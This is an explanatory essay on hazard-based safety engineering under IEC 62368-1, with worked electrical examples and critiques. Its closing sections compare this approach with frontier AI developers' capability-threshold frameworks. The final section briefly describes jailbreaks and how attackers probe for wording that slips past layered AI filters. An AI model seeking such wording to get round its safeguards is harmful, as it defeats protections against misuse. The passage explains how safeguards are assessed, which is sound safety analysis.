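A safeguard can weaken the energy, slow its transfer, divert it, switch off the source, enclose the source or put a barrier in front of the body. But many parts that incidentally do one of these things do not count as safeguards. For example, functional insulation separates two conductors so that a circuit works properly. Under Ecma's definition, it does not count as protection against shock, although it may reduce the likelihood of a fire.

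In another example, manufacturers can place conductors closer together on a circuit board that has a suitable protective coating. Most boards have a solder mask, the usually green layer that keeps solder off the copper during assembly. UL Solutions' *Questions and answers to IEC 62368-1* explains that an ordinary solder mask generally doesn't qualify for the smaller distances unless it passes the standard's tests for coatings. UL's programme tests such masks for flammability but not as insulation.

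Whether a part qualifies as a safeguard also depends on where it is used. Ivans describes a transformer that separates people from the mains inside a power supply. In an ordinary indoor product, it might face voltage surges of 1,500 volts and surrounding air at 25 °C. If the same power supply goes into an electricity meter's socket on an outside wall, the transformer has to withstand surges of 4,000 volts and air at 65 °C. It then runs at 120 °C, but ordinary insulation systems are typically rated for 105 °C. Indoors, assuming the same rise above the surrounding air, it would run at about 80 °C, well within that rating.

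#### Strength and access

A case that cracks when someone drops the product may stop being a safeguard. The standard therefore has tests in which a laboratory drops products, strikes enclosures and pushes on parts with steady forces of 10 to 250 newtons, the largest of which is about the weight of 25 kg. A stress relief test checks whether heat makes moulded plastic shrink or warp enough to expose something dangerous.

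Testers also check what people can reach. Under Ecma's standard, they try to insert a jointed model of an adult's finger into every opening, without appreciable force. They then push a rigid finger against the product with a force of 30 newtons. A toddler's finger may fit through an opening that stops an adult's, so if children are likely to have access, they repeat the check with two smaller probes, one of them for children under three, and a force of 10 newtons.

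#### Insulation distances

Air can act as insulation if there is enough of it. **Clearance**, the shortest distance between two conductors through air, has to be long enough to stop a voltage surge from jumping the gap. **Creepage distance** is the shortest path between them along the surface of an insulating material. Dust and moisture on that surface can gradually form a conducting track, so the required distance depends on the material and on how dirty the surroundings are.

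Reinforced insulation needs twice the creepage distance of basic insulation. At 250 volts, on common circuit-board material in a normal indoor environment, the distances are 5 mm for reinforced insulation and 2.5 mm for basic. Designers sometimes cut a slot through the board between the mains circuit and the output so that the surface path has to go around it.

#### Safety interlocks

A safety interlock either keeps people out until a hazard has gone or removes the hazard when they gain access. For example, a switch may cut power to a printer's motor when someone opens the cover. The IEC lists interlocks as possible basic, supplementary and reinforced safeguards against moving parts, so the term alone does not indicate how reliable an interlock must be.

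Ecma's annex on interlocks covers accidental reactivation, fail-safe operation and override. In the printer, a finger accidentally pressing the switch should not restart the motor while the cover is open. If the switch breaks, the motor should stay off. An engineer may need to override the switch to watch the mechanism run, but the printer should not go back to its owner with the switch still overridden.

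The switch might cut the power directly, or it might signal software to stop the motor. In the second case, safety depends on a control system working correctly, which engineers call functional safety. IEC 62368-1 leaves functional safety to another standard, IEC 61508, with one narrow exception. According to BSI's commentary, the equipment covered by IEC 62368-1 includes computers that can control safety systems, so functional safety rules would have to extend to computer processes and software.

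#### Why two safeguards must not share a cause of failure

Ecma's definition of supplementary insulation requires it to be independent of the basic insulation. Suppose each of the two layers fails in 1 product in 1,000. If the failures are independent, you can multiply the two rates, and both layers fail in 1 product in a million. But if 1 product in 10,000 runs hot enough to melt both layers, they fail together at least 100 times as often.

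Shared causes of failure can be hard to see in a list of parts. A loose wire may bridge both layers, which is one reason to fix conductors firmly in place. Ivans warns that the wire coating, tape and plastic in a transformer can react with each other at high temperatures and form contaminants, even if each material is suitable by itself. Laboratories therefore age the materials together through repeated heating cycles.

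Basic insulation combined with an earthed metal case is less exposed to this problem than two layers of the same plastic, because heat that melts plastic will not usually break an earth connection.

### A laptop charger from source to safeguard

An imaginary two-pin charger plugs into a 230-volt socket and supplies 20 volts at up to 3.25 amperes, or 65 watts. Its users are ordinary persons.

| Energy source | Class | Safeguard |
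|---|---|---|
| Mains circuits, for shock | ES3 | Double or reinforced insulation |
| Mains circuits, for fire | PS3 | Flame-resistant materials and a fire enclosure, or measures and tests to prevent ignition |
| Output, for shock | ES1 | None |
| Output, for fire | PS2 | Flame-resistant materials, or measures and tests to prevent ignition |
| Plastic case at 65 °C, touched for a few seconds | TS1 | None |
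| Plug pins just after unplugging | ES3 | Resistors that drain the stored charge |

#### The mains side

The charger first converts the mains to about 325 volts DC, so everything on the mains side of the circuit is ES3. Waltek Testing Group also classifies mains circuits as ES3 in a test report on a product with its own power unit. The report form has separate columns for basic, supplementary and reinforced safeguards.

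*Protection classes for electrical equipment*, from the Swedish electrical safety authority Elsäkerhetsverket, describes the two usual ways to provide this protection. Class I equipment combines basic insulation with an earth connection, while Class II equipment uses double or reinforced insulation. These Roman numerals classify whole products and are unrelated to the three energy classes. The imaginary charger has no earth pin, so it has to be Class II. Its plastic case can serve as reinforced insulation and as the fire enclosure if it meets the requirements for both.

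#### The output

The charger's 20-volt output is far below the ES1 limit of 60 volts for direct current, so anyone may touch it. But it stays harmless only if the mains can't reach it, so its most important safeguard is the insulation inside the charger.

Nute's slides list three kinds of component that cross this boundary in a typical power supply. The transformer transfers power, an opto-isolator sends a control signal as light, and a small "Y capacitor" reduces electrical interference. In the charger, each must qualify as reinforced protection, because a failure in any of them could connect the user to the mains.

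The capacitor passes a little alternating current even when it is working. At 230 volts and 50 Hz, a 2.2-nanofarad capacitor passes about 0.16 milliamperes (2π × frequency × capacitance × voltage). That is within the ES1 limit of 0.5 milliamperes, although some people may feel it as a faint tingle when they touch a metal laptop.

UL Solutions warns that a switching power supply can generate higher voltages internally than those at its terminals, so the designer has to check whether a fault could bring one of them to the output. If a failed regulator raised the output to 30 volts, the output would still be ES1.

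For fire, a 65-watt output exceeds the PS1 limit of 15 watts. It is PS2 if it can't deliver more than 100 watts after 5 seconds, even under the worst single fault. A limiter that acts at 4 amperes would hold it to 80 watts at 20 volts, but the designer also has to check what happens if the limiter fails.

#### The case

Someone who unplugs the charger touches it for a few seconds. For that length of contact, plastic at 65 °C is TS1 and needs no safeguard. If the same electronics were in an adapter on a cable, the adapter might lie against a person's leg for more than a minute, and at 65 °C it would be TS3.

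A warning would be a weak remedy, since people may fall asleep with a laptop beside them. The designer could make the circuit more efficient instead. Raising the charger's efficiency from 90% to 94% cuts its heat output from about 7.2 watts to about 4.1 watts while it delivers 65 watts. If the case's temperature rise above a 25 °C room is proportional to the heat, the case temperature falls from 65 °C to about 48 °C, the TS1 limit for long contact. This is inherently safe design, because it works without anyone having to notice or do anything.

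#### The plug pins

Suppose the charger has a 330-nanofarad capacitor across its mains input, charged to 325 volts when someone unplugs the charger. A capacitor of this size has two seconds to drain to the limit, which is 60 volts for ES1 and 120 volts for ES2.

The designer can connect two 5.6-megohm resistors in parallel across the capacitor. The voltage after t seconds is

V = 325 × e^(−t/RC)

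where R is the combined resistance in ohms and C is the capacitance in farads. With both resistors working, R is 2.8 megohms and the voltage falls to about 37 volts in two seconds, which is ES1. If one resistor breaks, the other reduces it to about 110 volts, which is ES2 and therefore acceptable after a single fault.

The tester's probe also drains the capacitor, which lowers the measured voltage. With one resistor broken, the voltage after two seconds would be 110 volts without a probe, but a common 10-megohm probe would show about 60 volts and a 100-megohm probe about 104. An annex in BSI's commentary covers 100-megohm probes and how a probe's resistance affects the result.

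## Whether classifying energy replaces listing failures

The designer of the imaginary charger had to consider a broken resistor, a failed regulator and a failed current limiter. This sits awkwardly with one of the main attractions of HBSE, the idea that designers who classify energy don't have to foresee everything that might go wrong. Nute's account of the method suggests an argument along these lines:

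1. Equipment can injure people only by transferring energy to or from their bodies.
2. Energy comes in only a few forms.
3. For each form, engineers know how much it takes to injure someone.
4. A safeguard that blocks the transfer works whatever caused the energy to be there.
5. Therefore, a designer who finds every energy source and guards the dangerous ones does not need to foresee every failure.

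For example, a mains wire inside a printer may come loose because of a poor solder joint, vibration, a fall during delivery or a careless repair. A designer who lists possible failures has to think of each of these, while one who classifies energy notes that the mains is ES3 and puts an insulating case around it. The case also protects people if the wire comes loose for a reason nobody thought of.

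The claim to completeness goes back to Gibson, the Cornell researcher whose work inspired HBSE. Gibson wrote, in a passage Nute quotes, that classifying injuries by form of energy lets the analysis be "exhaustive and conceptually clear". A list of failures could not be similarly exhaustive, because new components fail in new ways.

There is some evidence that the approach helps. Ecma International's *Guidance and Comparison between 60950-1 and 62368-1* (2013) notes that the old computing standard did not specifically address injury from chemicals, while the new one has a chapter on it. Chemical energy is on Gibson's list, so a committee working through the forms of energy would notice the gap, whereas one working from past incidents might not notice it until someone got hurt.

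### Testing the premises

The claim that injury requires energy transfer is the easiest to challenge. *Applied Safety Science and Engineering Techniques (ASSET™)*, a 2010 paper by the UL engineer Thomas Lanzisero reprinted by *In Compliance Magazine*, describes UL's extension of HBSE. It points out that a small part can choke a child by blocking the air the body needs. A defender of HBSE could reply that the part still presses on the airway, but a designer would have to identify dangerous parts by their size, not by a limit in joules. ASSET keeps the three-block model but allows the source to be an object or a substance and the harm to come from a blocked transfer.

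Mark Ortlieb, a regulatory engineer at Brain Corp, raised another difficulty after Nute argued that injury depends on energy per unit of time. He imagined a very light needle moving at 1 mm per hour, which could eventually pierce the skin. A needle pushed with a force of 1 newton at that speed delivers only about 0.3 millionths of a watt. Energy does reach the body, but the injury depends on how small an area the force acts on.

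Energy has few forms, but knowing them helps less than it might seem. Sources of mechanical energy include a needle, a fan blade and a falling television, and each needs a different measurement. A designer can also overlook a source of a familiar form, such as a compressed spring that stays still until a latch opens. Finding every source therefore takes some of the imagination needed to find every failure, although a product has far fewer energy sources than ways to fail.

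Engineers do not always know the harmful levels either. The standard relies on judgement for hinges and gears, for example. But when engineers do not know the level, they can declare the source to be class 3, unless people have to touch it.

The claim about safeguards matters most, and it holds well for simple barriers. A plastic case can keep fingers away from a live wire without detecting a fault. But a failure can raise the energy beyond what the case can withstand, or damage the case itself. ASSET therefore includes checks that classifying the energy does not cover: whether a safeguard is durable, whether it gets in the way so much that people remove it, and whether it creates a new hazard. For instance, a fire enclosure with too few openings could contain flames but make the product run hotter.

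The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that designers do not have to trace every failure to its cause. They still have to know how high a failure could raise the energy and whether it could defeat the safeguard.

### Where the standards still list failures

IEC 62368-1 has an annex of tests for normal, abnormal and single fault conditions, because a source's class depends on its behaviour in all three. The 2002 standard from Ecma International, on which the committee built, shows what such a catalogue contains:

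| Type of condition | What the tester simulates |
|---|---|
| Abnormal conditions that an ordinary person might cause | Covered vents, a wrongly set voltage selector, the maximum load on the outputs, a raised supply voltage, reversed batteries, blocked motors, maximum power to an audio amplifier |
| Single faults | Short circuits across functional insulation on circuit boards or across air gaps, short circuits inside semiconductors, shorted or disconnected passive components, earth faults in heating elements, components that run continuously |
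| Overloads | Overloaded transformers and motors |

This is a list of failures, but a short and general one. It also has some of the advantage of the energy approach, because the tester does not need to know why a capacitor might short-circuit. The test is the same whether the cause is age, a voltage surge or a cracked casing.

The work is in applying the list of failures to a product. A circuit board with 200 two-terminal components, each of which can fail as a short or an open circuit, has 400 possible single faults. Engineers do not normally test all of them. They examine the circuit to find the ones that could matter, which is already a form of failure analysis.

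Ecma advises engineers to use fault trees or similar methods to establish whether safety is involved. This advice conflicts with the view that HBSE can replace those methods, because an engineer who followed it would analyze failures first to find out whether the energy rules applied.

The committee also decided which energy sources to classify without considering faults. In the third edition, the class of an X-ray source takes single faults into account, but the class of a personal music player's sound does not, so a fault that made the player dangerously loud would not change its class. This is probably because listeners can take their earphones off when the music is too loud, whereas nobody can feel X-rays.

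IEC 60601-1, the main safety standard for medical equipment, is more open-ended. According to Intertek's *Single Fault Condition* (2011), testers consider the faults the standard names and those the manufacturer finds in its own risk analysis. They must simulate, physically or on paper, the failure of any single component that could lead to a hazardous situation. This precaution is sensible for equipment attached to a patient, but the result depends more on how thorough the manufacturer was.

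### What a single fault leaves out

Testers apply one fault at a time and follow its direct consequences, largely because there are too many combinations of faults to test. The board with 400 possible single faults has 79,600 possible pairs.

The usual justification is that two independent faults rarely happen together, but the first can stay hidden for years, leaving time for a second. If one of the two resistors that drain the charger's capacitor breaks, the charger still works and nobody notices. Suppose each resistor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing within ten years. By the end of that time, both will have failed in about 1 charger in a million. If owners could see the first failure and threw the charger away within a day, both would fail in only about 1 charger in 1.8 billion.

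The rule also separates faults from unusual use, so the tests exclude a fan failure that occurs while a blanket covers the vents, unless the blanket caused the failure.

ASSET counts faults differently. If a product relies on a protective device to deal with some condition, engineers should assume that condition is present and treat the device's failure as the single fault. For a surge protector, the engineer asks what happens if it fails during a surge. This is stricter than assuming it fails when there is no surge, and it better tests whether people depend on one device.

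### Why functional safety is outside the scope

All of these tests assume that something has broken or that someone has used the product in an unusual way. Software can be dangerous without either, because it may contain an instruction that is wrong for the circumstances.

According to BSI's commentary, IEC 62368-1 excludes functional safety because the rules would otherwise have to cover the software of computers that control safety systems. The same model of desktop computer might be used to edit photographs in one building and monitor a chemical plant in another, and its manufacturer could hardly show that the operating system would keep every such plant safe. Ecma similarly warned in 2002 that process controllers and air traffic control equipment might need additional requirements.

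This is a good reason to leave out what a computer does to other equipment, but a weaker one for leaving out software that protects the product itself. A manufacturer that uses software to keep its product from overheating knows what the software controls and what happens if it fails. The committee could have covered that software and still excluded the chemical plant. Test houses would then also have had to assess code, which is different work from measuring voltages and temperatures.

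### A network switch that relies on software

In Compliance Magazine's *Developing the Dynamic Hazard-Based Safety Engineering by Introducing the Control-Oriented Model* (2025) reprints a paper that won the best paper award at an IEEE product compliance symposium in 2024. It argues that the exclusion leaves a gap, using the example of a large network switch (a device that directs data between computers) cooled by a tray of fans:

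1. One fan develops an internal short circuit, which also shorts the power line that feeds the other fans.
2. A protective circuit cuts the power to the whole tray, so every fan stops.
3. A microcontroller reports the problem to the switch's main processor.
4. The processor orders the power supply to shut the switch down.

If either of the last two steps fails, the switch keeps heating up without cooling. The usual test, stopping one fan from turning, would not reveal this because the other fans keep running. A tester who short-circuited the fan would see the software work once, but IEC 62368-1 gives no method for judging how reliable the software is. Under ASSET's way of counting, the shorted fan would be the given condition and the software failure would be the fault to examine.

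The software also has to act in time. Suppose a chip gives off 400 watts into a 500-gram aluminium heat sink. If no heat escapes, the heat sink warms by about 0.9 °C per second and takes about 50 seconds to rise by 45 °C. If the chip can withstand no more than that rise, the software has to detect the fault and react in less than 50 seconds. A microcontroller that checks the fans every 10 seconds leaves a comfortable margin, but a processor that takes a minute to restart after an update exceeds the limit.

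A remote update that increases a fan's speed could raise its energy class after a laboratory has approved the product, even if the hardware hasn't changed and nothing has failed. Under the standard's formula, the imaginary plastic-bladed fan discussed earlier is MS1 at 2,000 revolutions per minute but MS2 at 3,000.

The paper's solution, dynamic HBSE, extends the three-block model with a controller that monitors and adjusts the energy source. The controller counts as a safeguard alongside the physical ones. The paper recommends developing software in a process where each design stage has a matching testing stage and, for hardware, estimating how often the protective circuit will fail dangerously.

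For example, suppose a temperature-sensing circuit fails 100 times per billion hours of operation:

| Type of failure | Failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Safe, because the switch shuts down | 60 |
| Dangerous, but a self-check detects it | 32 |
| Dangerous and undetected | 8 |

The safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either safe or detected, is 92%. If 100,000 switches ran for a year, about 7 would develop an undetected dangerous failure. These failures would cause overheating only if the cooling also failed.

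The example is convincing evidence that the gap exists. Some of the paper's other criticisms are less fair. One is that the standard explicitly accounts for time in fire and burns but not, or not directly, in shock and radiation. But the shock limits for single pulses depend on their duration, and a music player's weekly sound dose depends on listening time.

Dynamic HBSE also returns to listing failures. The paper recommends fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and hazard and operability studies, in which a team applies words such as "no", "less" and "delay" to each function. For the fans, the team would ask what happens if there is no airflow, too little airflow, or airflow that starts too late. The paper acknowledges that failure modes and effects analysis may miss failures that occur together and interactions between hardware and software. Once safety depends on a controller,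 engineers can no longer claim the completeness that Gibson's list seemed to offer.

### HBSE and risk assessment

In the most direct debate about HBSE, a 2022 exchange on an email list, Nute called risk assessment subjective. Two teams may rate the same hazard very differently, depending on how cautious their members are. But with HBSE, he could say at once that every mains circuit is hazardous and needs safeguards.

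Doug Nix, who teaches risk assessment for machinery, conceded much of this. He agreed that people are bad at estimating probability and called assessments based on opinion "unrepeatable and therefore unscientific". He also warned that when someone attaches numbers to opinions, people trust the arithmetic even if the numbers are arbitrary.

Another engineer on the list, Douglas Powell, described one way this can go wrong. In failure modes and effects analysis, teams often multiply ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and act only on high scores. The ratings below are imaginary:

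| Fault | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product of all three | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could kill someone, but easy to detect | 10 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Minor, but hard to detect | 3 | 5 | 5 | 75 | 15 |

A company that acts only on scores above 50 would fix the minor fault and ignore the deadly one. Powell proposes using only severity and likelihood to decide when to act.

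Nix still thought that engineers need both methods. His strongest point was that they often have to decide without data, and a rough assessment is better than none. He accepted that HBSE improves on ordinary risk assessment by leaving out probability, the part that people estimate worst. Leaving it out implies that any hazard will eventually harm someone, but Nix did not object and noted that a Canadian workplace safety standard is based on the same assumption.

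The two methods are closer than Nute suggested, because the committee that wrote IEC 62368-1 built its own estimates of probability into the standard. Testing one fault at a time makes sense only if two faults rarely coincide, and a reinforced safeguard can replace two others only if it rarely fails. According to BSI's commentary, the committee considered risk assessment when it developed the standard. HBSE therefore moves much of the estimating from the designer to the committee. This makes the results more consistent, but the committee's rules may suit unusual products badly.

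UL came to a similar view. *Hazard based safety engineering in relation to injury epidemiology and etiology* (Lanzisero, 2014) presents HBSE as a way to support risk assessment. In Lanzisero's earlier ASSET paper, engineers start with a fault tree that has an injury at the top and, beneath it, the hazardous energy and exposed body part needed to cause it. They then work up from individual components with failure modes and effects analysis. UL has used this combination to study fires in lithium-ion batteries.

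UL was the main teacher of HBSE, so its decision to add these methods is good evidence that classifying energy was not enough for the harder cases. But UL also sells workshops on ASSET, which gives it a reason to present plain HBSE as incomplete.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenges both approaches. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she criticises the common assumption that accidents are uncontrolled releases of energy, because missing or incorrect information can also lead to losses.

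One of her examples is the American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer, as the chart suggested. In the computer, "R" stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. The aircraft's kinetic energy killed people, but every airliner in flight has a great deal of it, so classifying it would not help a designer prevent this accident. It might help to ask why the computer did not warn the pilot that he had chosen a more distant beacon.

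Listing component failures would not necessarily help either. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an American missile silo with a lift for raising a fuelled missile to the surface. The designers of its counterweights had not considered that crews would need to bring a fuelled missile back down. On the first attempt, the mechanism held until the last five feet, when the missile dropped and destroyed the silo. An engineer who checked each part against its specification could have missed the problem, because the specification was incomplete.

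Leveson argues that software makes such accidents more common. Fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis date from a time when machines were simpler, and she reports in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that she watched engineers struggle for twenty years to apply them to software. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she explains that software does not wear out or break at random. It causes losses when it does what its developers intended and that turns out to be unsafe, usually because the requirements were wrong or incomplete.

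A second safeguard may not help in such cases, since two programs written to the same mistaken requirement can make the same mistake. Redundancy can also add errors. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the system that managed the redundancy. This result is a strong reason for caution about extending the standard's double safeguards to software.

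Leveson would treat safety as a control problem. Engineers first state what the system must never do, then ask whether its controllers can prevent it. A controller acts on a model of the system, so engineers also have to ask when that model could be wrong. For the network switch, the rule might be that it must never run without enough cooling. Suppose the microcontroller loses power along with the fans, and the main processor is programmed to assume all is well when it receives no fault reports. The switch would then overheat even though its processor did what its developers intended. Leveson's method leads an engineer to ask what the processor does when the reports stop.

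Software in most electronic products can burn or shock someone only through the product's energy, and hardware can limit that energy. For example, a thermal fuse would cut the power to an overheating switch whatever mistake the programmers had made. The completeness argument for HBSE is strongest here because the designer does not have to foresee the mistake.

The reply works when a fixed limit separates safe from dangerous operation, but not when the same energy is useful at one moment and dangerous at the next. The force a robot arm needs to lift a box may be enough to break a finger, so its safety depends on sensing what is in the way. The committee behind IEC 62368-1 notes that robots traditionally fall under ISO standards instead.

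Leveson wants to extend the older methods rather than discard them, and she wrote in 2026 that scientific comparisons with those methods were only beginning. Her cases come mostly from aerospace and chemical plants, so her criticism applies more strongly to the network switch than to a simple charger, whose main safeguard is a layer of plastic.

### Injury and recall data

Injury data could settle some of this disagreement, but advocates and critics of HBSE rely on reasoning and examples. Nute's emails, the ASSET paper and the paper on dynamic HBSE do not compare injury rates before and after manufacturers adopted IEC 62368-1.

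Recalls of phone chargers and power banks are a poor measure of how well IEC 62368-1 works. Laboratories test only samples, so a manufacturer may recall an approved power bank because a later batch contained faulty battery cells. Other recalled products may never have met the standard. The number of recalls also depends on how many products people buy and how closely regulators look for problems.

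A fair comparison would count injuries per product in use, for similar products built to the old and new standards. This would be hard to do well because manufacturers could put power supplies approved under the old rules into new products for years, and many older products are still in people's homes. The difference may also be small, since the committee was aiming for roughly the same level of protection.

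Detecting a small difference in injury rates would take a very large study. Suppose 1 charger in a million built to the old standard injures someone each year, and the new standard cuts that rate by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need a year of data on about 350 million chargers of each kind, with about 350 injuries from the old chargers and 280 from the new ones.

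## AI safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capability levels

Several AI developers have published policies that broadly resemble IEC 62368-1. Each policy names abilities that would let an AI model help cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out the protections the developer plans to have in place once a model has those abilities. The level of ability that calls for stronger protection is called a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts nine companies whose policies include such thresholds.

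The best-known policies belong to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

### From biosafety levels to safety arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on the four biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each biosafety level requires stricter containment than the one below it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next ASL.

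In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, "AI Safety Level" (ASL) could originally mean either a kind of model or a set of protections. Since the October 2024 revision, the term has referred only to the protections, and the policy has used "Capability Thresholds" for the capabilities that require stronger ones. IEC 62368-1 similarly defines its energy source classes separately from its safeguards.

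In March 2025 the company also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before it reached the level below. It had found that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model may be strong in biology and weak at hacking. IEC 62368-1 avoids this problem by giving a source a separate class for each kind of harm.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy no longer lists controls for future capability levels, because the company found such lists too rigid. It instead calls for a developer to make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained.

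The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company will not commit to doing alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or when every competitor with such models has strong protections that Anthropic does not yet match.

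OpenAI's policy has changed less. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI was still applying these thresholds in September 2026. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

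Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its September 2025 framework pairs them with recommended security levels and a review before release.

### Thresholds for biological weapons

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons. The Google DeepMind row below follows the September 2025 framework.

| Company and threshold | What the model could do | How the company tests for it | Safeguards |
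|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No fixed test; the company presents its evidence in regular Risk Reports | ASL-3 protections: filters on requests and answers, controls on who may bypass them, attack testing and security against theft |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need | As above | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
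| OpenAI, High | Give meaningful help to novices making known threats | Automated tests, then closer study such as expert trials | Safeguards against misuse and theft before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people | As above | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, first level | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Early-warning tests with an alert level set below the threshold | Security against theft, and a reviewed safety argument before release |

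The companies roughly agree on the lower threshold, which is serious help for someone who is not an expert. They disagree more about the baseline for measuring help. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's suggested baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model provides less additional help if the baseline already includes other capable models.

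Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards against novel weapons to the industry than it plans for itself. It recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. For itself, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop.

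### Who sets the limits

Manufacturers sit on the committee that writes IEC 62368-1, but none can change a limit alone to suit its own product, as an AI developer can with its own safety framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, while the IEC published four editions of its standard in 13 years.

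Frequent revisions are understandable when the technology changes this fast, and Anthropic publishes a log of them, but some change the thresholds themselves. One threshold covers AI that automates AI research, and Anthropic considers it met if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include such automation. In July 2026, the company clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. The clarification is sensible because steady progress is less alarming than accelerating progress, but Anthropic was interpreting its own limit while building the models the limit applies to.

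*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The law therefore enforces promises that the developer wrote, which could make a cautious company promise less. Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough.

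### Numbers and descriptions

An engineer using the electrical standard can compare a voltmeter reading with a limit of 60 volts, whereas the biological thresholds use phrases such as "significantly help", which two evaluators could reasonably interpret differently.

Some of the definitions include numbers, but these describe the feared event and do not specify what score on which test would show that a model could cause it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's footnotes on novel weapons describe a team with millions of dollars, a pool of perhaps hundreds of specialists and consequences comparable to those of COVID-19.

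Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closer to a measurement. Models meet it if they replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if they double the rate of progress. The policy gives an example of doubling. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, "effective" scale grows ninefold. Two normal years bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9), so 81-fold growth in one year would count as double the rate. The company must still judge whether AI caused the change.

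Anthropic has also abandoned some of its earlier numbers. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the point of danger, much as an engineer leaves a margin below a limit. Anthropic dropped the buffer in its 2024 rewrite because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. Anthropic (2026) also records that some early tests lacked basic elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities. An engineer would make a similar mistake by measuring a power supply without looking for its maximum output.

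### An independent score of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, carried out the most detailed evaluation of what these policies commit companies to. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each score with the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

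Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

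The second row covers thresholds. A company that copied all of its peers' best practices would still reach only 39%, so even the best current practices fall short. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often use subjective words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. METR likewise describes xAI and Magic as unusual for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

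Stelling and colleagues use an ideal that is close to the logic of IEC 62368-1. A developer would choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for safeguards, and pair them in an if-then rule. For example, if a model's score on a biology test passed a set value, its filters would have to withstand skilled attackers for at least a set number of hours. Risk modelling would justify both values. The electrical standard similarly pairs a voltage limit with an insulation test.

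SaferAI scored the companies against an ideal it helped develop, so a critic could reject both the ideal and the percentages. The evaluation covers only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. It also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which added regular Risk Reports but weakened the promise to pause.

The criticism that the policies leave too much to discretion has held up well. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit. That discretion allowed a cautious decision here, but an outsider could not have predicted the pause by checking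 a model against a threshold.

### Whether safeguards are counted and tested

IEC 62368-1 requires two safeguards, or one reinforced safeguard, between an ordinary person and a class 3 energy source. None of the three AI policies has a rule that ties the number of safeguards to the level of danger. Anthropic's 2024 plan for ASL-3 described four layers, a number that came from the design: access controls, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions).

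Counting layers would also be weaker evidence of safety for AI safeguards than it is for insulation. Suppose one filter checks requests and another checks answers, and each misses 1 harmful exchange in 100. If the misses are independent, only 1 harmful exchange in 10,000 gets past both. But an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers will also look for wording that gets past both filters, so the misses are unlikely to be independent.

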